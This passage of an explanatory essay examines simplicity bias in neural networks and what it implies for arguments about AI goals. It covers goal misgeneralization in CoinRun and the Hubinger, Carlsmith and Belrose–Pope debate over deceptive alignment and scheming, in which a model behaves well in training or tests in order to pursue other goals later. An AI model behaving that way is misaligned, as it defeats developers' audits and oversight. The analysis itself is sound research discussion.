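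A measure of simplicity must therefore start from some description of the inputs. For a network this choice isn't arbitrary, because the network receives either the x bits or the u bits, and its architecture treats single inputs differently from their products. Given the u bits, the same kernel calculation would favour the old parity by 0.943 to 0.057. The architecture and input format together serve as the coding language, so a study of simplicity has to include them as well as the abstract function.

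### Three features with three rankings

Even with a fixed description of the inputs, common measures can disagree. Take 101 bits valued ±1 and consider three features:

- The signed vote flips a fixed, arbitrary half or so of the bits and takes the majority.
- The short parity is the product of bits 17 and 64.
- The full parity is the product of all 101 bits.

Boolean functions can be compared by three measures of simplicity. The first, based on linear pieces, is the number of parallel cuts needed to separate the two labels. The second, based on frequency, is average sensitivity, which equals the average number of input bits in a function's parities when each parity is weighted by its squared coefficient. The third is description length in a language that has votes and parities built in, counting only the bits needed to specify which input bits are involved and with what signs.

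| Feature | Parallel cuts | Average frequency | Extra description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed vote | 1 | 8.0 | 101 bits |
| Short parity | 2 | 2 | 12 bits |
| Full parity | 101 | 101 | 0 bits |

Each of the three features is the simplest by a different measure. The signed vote has the fewest pieces, the short parity has the lowest frequency, and the full parity has the shortest description. The claim that networks prefer "the simpler feature" therefore doesn't predict which of these they will prefer until someone chooses a measure.

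An ordinary network is least likely to learn the full parity, since networks did worse than guessing on a parity of only five bits when they trained on half of its inputs. The full parity would count as very complex by prequential cost, even though its program is short. It is less clear whether a network would learn the signed vote or the short parity. With the vote, each bit provides a weak training signal of its own from the start, while with the short parity no single bit provides any signal, but only two bits are involved. The amount of data and the architecture could both affect the result.

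Counting parameters is also an unreliable way to measure simplicity. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) give the example of the curves sin αx, which have one adjustable parameter, α. For any number of suitably placed points, and any pattern of positive and negative labels on them, some value of α matches the pattern. Specifying that value can take many digits, and a parameter count leaves this complexity out.

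### Whether simplicity explains generalization

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this ambiguity leaves a gap in explanations of why networks predict well on new data. In classical learning theory, if a class of functions cannot fit arbitrary labels on any large set of inputs, then with enough examples every function in the class has a training error close to its true error. Researchers call such a class simple, but its individual functions need not be. The guarantee is the same for a list of 1,000 very complicated functions as for a list of 1,000 functions with short descriptions.

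Neural networks fall outside this guarantee because they can fit random labels. In newer explanations, training selects a simple function from among the many that fit the data, so "simple" describes a single function rather than a class. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting a single function's simplicity to generalization, and they doubt that a robust one exists, because such simplicity depends on the encoding. In their view, the name "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the data look like an established principle.

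Wilson gives what looks like a counterexample. Assign every function h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with weights that add up to at most 1. Let R(h) be the true error rate of h and R̂(h) its error rate on n training examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ)/(2n)]

The proof starts with a single function h fixed in advance, whose training error is below its true error by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this limit equal to δP(h) and solving for ε gives the bound for h. The failure probabilities of all the functions add up to at most δ, so the bound holds for all of them at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

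If P(h) = 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of a program for h, functions with shorter programs get tighter error bounds. With 12,000 examples, δ = 0.01 and no training errors, the bound on the true error rate is 13% for a function with a 600-bit program and 2.3% for one with a 12-bit program. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a distribution over functions and can be tighter when many similar networks fit the data. Researchers can apply such bounds by compressing a trained network and measuring the size of the compressed file, and Wilson reports informative bounds for models with billions of parameters. Mingard and colleagues make a similar argument using their function prior instead of program length.

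Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the guarantee depends on the choice of prior. The bound holds for any prior weights, so we could give the most convoluted function a weight of 1/2 and it would have a better guarantee than any short program. The guarantee is strong only if the functions that fit the data are ones we weighted highly beforehand. Favoring short programs is therefore a good choice only if real data have short explanations.

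*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) supports that assumption with evidence. Almost all random labellings are incompressible, but Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of many real datasets far below their raw size. They also rearranged tabular data, including airline delay records, into images and trained convolutional networks on them. Although these architectures were designed for photographs, bounds based on compression still accounted for most of the networks' accuracy. The networks' bias towards low complexity therefore seems useful well beyond the kind of data they were designed for.

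Both sides are partly right. Wilson's theorem applies to individual functions, and it gives a guarantee once training has found a compressible function that fits the data. But it does not single out simplicity or explain why real data are compressible. Sterkenburg and colleagues list several possible answers, including that the world is simple, that people collect and organize data in ways that create simple patterns, and that the assumption of compressibility holds only in particular fields. Goldblum and colleagues' results make the assumption more credible but do not show which answer is correct.

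Neither position establishes what a network does on conflict inputs. Like Madhow and Wang's theorem about random networks, Wilson's bound covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data. In the four-bit example, the bound may be looser for the parity than for x₁, but it holds for both. The missing theorem about simple functions, if proved, would have the same limitation. Goldblum and colleagues likewise distinguish the problems on which a learner generalizes poorly from its failures on inputs unlike those in training.

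The bound would cover conflict inputs only if the training data included some of them, but then the two features would no longer both predict every training label.

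## What the theories support in arguments about AI goals

Two goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour afterwards. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, therefore use theories of simplicity bias to argue about which goal a system will learn. These theories describe how networks learn functions from labelled data. Applying them to goals takes several more steps, and the evidence for those steps is much weaker.

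### Goals that agree during training

A goal resembles a label-perfect feature if acting on it gets a perfect score on every training example. A situation in which two such goals call for different actions then corresponds to a conflict input. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) introduces the problem with a network that learns to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, then sees the same shapes with the colours swapped. The comparison is a good one because in both cases two different features or goals fit the training data equally well. Hubinger's claim that such networks always follow colour is too strong as a general rule, since changing a feature's size or the optimizer can change which feature the network follows.

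The standard example with goals comes from the video game CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to a numerical reward. The agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. As Levine recounts, placing the coin elsewhere showed that the agent had learned to move right instead of to reach the coin.

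More varied training can fix this. A reader commenting on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) reports that placing the coin at random in about 2% of training episodes was enough. Moving right then no longer earned the full reward, but countless odd rules that fit the training episodes still did. The agent learned the intended rule instead of one of these, which suggests that a bias towards simple functions can also help.

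A linear policy shows what can decide the choice when the coin never moves. Suppose it receives a constant input of size b and a second input that is +s when the coin is to the right and −s when it is to the left. In training, the input is always (b, s) and the correct action is always to move right. Gradient descent from zero therefore makes the weights proportional to (b, s). When the coin is on the left, the output is proportional to

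b² − s²

so the agent moves right if b is larger and towards the coin if s is larger. Levine notes that for linear policies the encoding of the input decides the outcome, whatever the random starting weights. For ordinary networks of finite width, predicting the outcome is an open problem, even with two hidden units. The bracket experiments are a partial exception to this lack of predictions, since Wang and Murfet correctly predicted the direction in which new data would shift the choice.

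### Why simplicity might favour deception

More varied training may not help with deceptive alignment, the hypothetical case in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "scheming" for models that do this to gain power. A deceptively aligned model would behave well on any input it recognized as part of training, so developers could not simply add the conflict inputs to the training data, as they could with the coin.

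Hubinger's argument assumes training so varied that every surviving model fully understands what its developers want. An aligned model might have that objective built in, or it might refer to a source that specifies it, such as a person's instructions. A deceptive model could have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training would serve nearly all of them. Hubinger also assumes that these models have the same world knowledge and planning procedure, so the lengths of their descriptions differ only because of their goals. As the developers' objective gets more complicated, the aligned models need longer descriptions but the deceptive one does not, so the deceptive model is the simplest if the objective is complicated enough.

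How much this matters depends on the size of the gap. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, a 10-bit advantage makes the deceptive model 1,024 times as likely. Hubinger considers it unclear whether the gap is closer to 10 bits or 10,000, and thinks a 10-bit gap would be much easier to overcome.

Deception also takes extra reasoning, because the model must work out that good behaviour serves its goal. A bias towards fast computation would therefore make deception less likely. Hubinger doubts that developers can rely on such a bias, because in one translation experiment the smallest networks that fitted the training data had the worst test loss. This evidence is indirect, since a network's size only roughly indicates how much reasoning it does.

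The simplicity argument assumes that similar training runs end at the same simple solution, whatever path they take. Hubinger argues separately that if the path does matter, then once a model understands its training, extending its existing goals into the distant future would be a small change that immediately improved its performance. The theories of simplicity bias provide little evidence for or against this second argument, because it depends on which changes are easy to make from a particular set of weights.

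### How much simpler a scheming goal could be

Carlsmith separates several meanings of "simple" that people in this debate often conflate. One is the length of the network's algorithm when written in an ordinary programming language. Another is the number of parameters the network uses to implement the algorithm. Some people also call a hypothesis simple because it has a high prior probability, which makes it true by definition that simple hypotheses are more likely. Carlsmith prefers to count parameters, because a network has a limited number of them and can use any it saves for something else.

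By this measure, the advantage of a scheming goal looks small. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts such as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the total. A schemer would not save even that much, because it too must understand honesty to imitate it. The relevant quantity is the number of extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. In Carlsmith's example, pleasure may be a simpler concept than wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect beauty, but someone who understands both may find one no harder to aim at than the other.

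About 50 bits are enough to specify one concept even among 2^50. At one parameter per bit, this is one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith compares the parameters saved by a simpler goal with the computation needed for the extra reasoning. In a network that can take 10,000 steps in sequence, using ten steps to decide to behave well would take 0.1% of the available computation. Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the extra reasoning uses more resources than the simpler goal saves.

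However, a 50-bit advantage is small only as a share of the network. If training selected models with probability 2^(−K), where K is the description length in bits, a 50-bit advantage would give odds of about 10^15 to 1. Carlsmith explicitly declines to assume this rule. The same gap can therefore be negligible or overwhelming, and nobody has measured how a goal's complexity in bits affects the probability that training produces it.

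A strong preference for simple goals would also imply that a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up with the goal "maximize hydrogen", if that were the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith doubts that it would, and suspects that the path of training matters. One could reply that concepts prominent in training become simpler to use as goals, but this would make the developers' intended goal simpler too.

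### Counting functions and counting weights

A related argument is based on the number of possible goals instead of their complexity. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to scheming, the argument is that many goals would motivate a model to scheme and few would make it behave well for the intended reason, so training will probably produce a schemer.

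Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would rule out successful machine learning. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers elsewhere, yet the network generalized to new sums. Other researchers rewarded failure on held-out examples and found networks that fit the training data but fail on new data. Many of these had weights close to those of networks that generalized well. So we can't infer how often training finds bad solutions from the number that exist. Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability and produces different answers depending on how one divides them up.

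This is a strong objection to arguments that count functions. In the four-bit example, giving equal weight to every function that fits the data gives x₁ a probability of 0.4%, but about 30% of very wide random networks that fit the data compute x₁.

Defenders of the counting argument can count settings of the weights instead of functions. A single simple function that generalizes can have more settings that compute it than all the functions that memorize combined. This version avoids the objection, and it is much the same as the simplicity argument, since both depend on the total probability of each kind of model. But nobody knows what share of the weight settings that fit a real assistant's training data would make the assistant a schemer, and the argument depends on that number.

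Carlsmith had already warned against treating every model as equally likely. If schemers outnumbered other models by 2^100 to 1, and each training step could halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps of selection against schemers would cancel that advantage. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version of the argument, in which the many routes to scheming make it a possibility worth taking seriously. Belrose and Pope object that people could once have said the same about memorization. Carlsmith gives about a 25% probability of scheming in a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level model trained by standard methods, while Belrose and Pope suggest 0.1% or less for scheming that emerges spontaneously.

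### Does spectral bias work against scheming?

Belrose and Pope also argue that spectral bias makes scheming less likely. A schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it has left training, while networks tend to learn functions that change slowly with their inputs.

A small calculation supports the direction of this argument. It uses the exponential kernel from the four-bit example, but the label is x₁ and x₄ is +1 on every training input, so x₄ = −1 is a cue that never appears in training. Both x₁ and x₁x₄ fit every training label, but x₁x₄ changes sign when the cue appears. The minimum-norm fit gives them coefficients of 0.80 and 0.20, so when the cue appears, the output still has the same sign as x₁ but is 61% of its usual size.

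If we double the size of the x₄ input, this falls to 14%. No input size reverses the preference in this kernel, but a strongly represented cue nearly removes it. A pretrained language model might already strongly represent whether it is being tested, in which case the cue would not be subtle to the network. Spectral bias is therefore some evidence against scheming, but how much depends on how strongly the model represents such cues, which the argument doesn't establish.

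### From Boolean functions to goals

The main experimental support for using simplicity in this debate comes from Mingard and colleagues, whose results both Hubinger and Carlsmith cite. In *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*, co-author Skalse presents this work to a wider audience as an explanation of generalization.

The results don't show that networks find the simplest function that fits the data, though people sometimes summarise them that way. In the tanh networks with large weights, most randomly drawn functions were complex despite the bias towards simple ones. If SGD samples functions in proportion to their volume, a preference for simple functions would come from the architecture and the distribution of weights, but this doesn't establish that SGD finds the simplest function that fits.

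Simplicity is also harder to measure for goals than for short strings of outputs. Researchers can list the outputs of a seven-bit function and compress the list. No such list exists for "help the user" or "gain power", and any estimate of their length depends on which concepts a network already has and how it stores them. In the four-bit example, renaming the bits swapped the simple and complex features. Storing concepts differently could likewise change which of two goals is simpler.

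### From functions to motives

The function prior P(f) depends only on a network's outputs, so it cannot favour one motive over another unless they lead to different behaviour somewhere. Hubinger's argument relies on more structure, dividing a model into knowledge, a planner and a goal. Hubinger offers this division as a convenient picture and does not expect real models to match it exactly.

Belrose and Pope doubt that a trained network will have a separate goal. In their view, a network learns many habits that depend on context, and a goal is a description people give to the resulting behaviour. As an illustration, they imagine a hospital system that generates many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect that, given enough plans, the system would pick ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating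 room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to scheme to prevent lawsuits, even though its code contains an explicit objective.

The example shows that an internal score need not become a general goal, but it doesn't rule out a network learning one. Measures of the weights, such as the learning coefficient, could in principle distinguish two mechanisms that behave alike. Researchers would first have to find a network with each mechanism, as they did for the bracket rules.

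### From labels to rewards

Mingard and colleagues' networks started from random weights, but developers of AI assistants start with a pretrained model and often train it further with reinforcement learning. The random-weight prior doesn't describe a pretrained model, and during reinforcement learning the model's own actions affect which situations it learns from.

Belrose and Pope point out that one common form of reinforcement learning still has a Bayesian interpretation. It maximizes the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. If p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving the response y to some prompt, and r(y) is the reward, the best possible policy is

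p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The starting model acts as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If a model gives one response 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and both earn the same reward, the odds are still 9 to 1 after training. This makes pretraining much more important than the functions that random networks compute. But the formula applies separately to each prompt, and the reward affects only the prompts used in training. The model's behavior on other prompts still depends on how the network generalizes, which is the original problem.

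The closest evidence comes from experiments in which language models fine-tuned with labels or rewards tended to follow the feature that was easier to extract. Those features were properties of text, such as an opening word, rather than long-term goals.

The same ambiguity can arise when developers test an AI assistant. If they train it directly on cases like those in a safety test, its score could improve because it has learned to behave well in general or only in that kind of scenario. Developers can distinguish between the two by auditing the assistant in other situations, just as they can use conflict inputs to distinguish between features. But audits measure only behaviour, so they cannot rule out that a model behaves well in them for some other reason.
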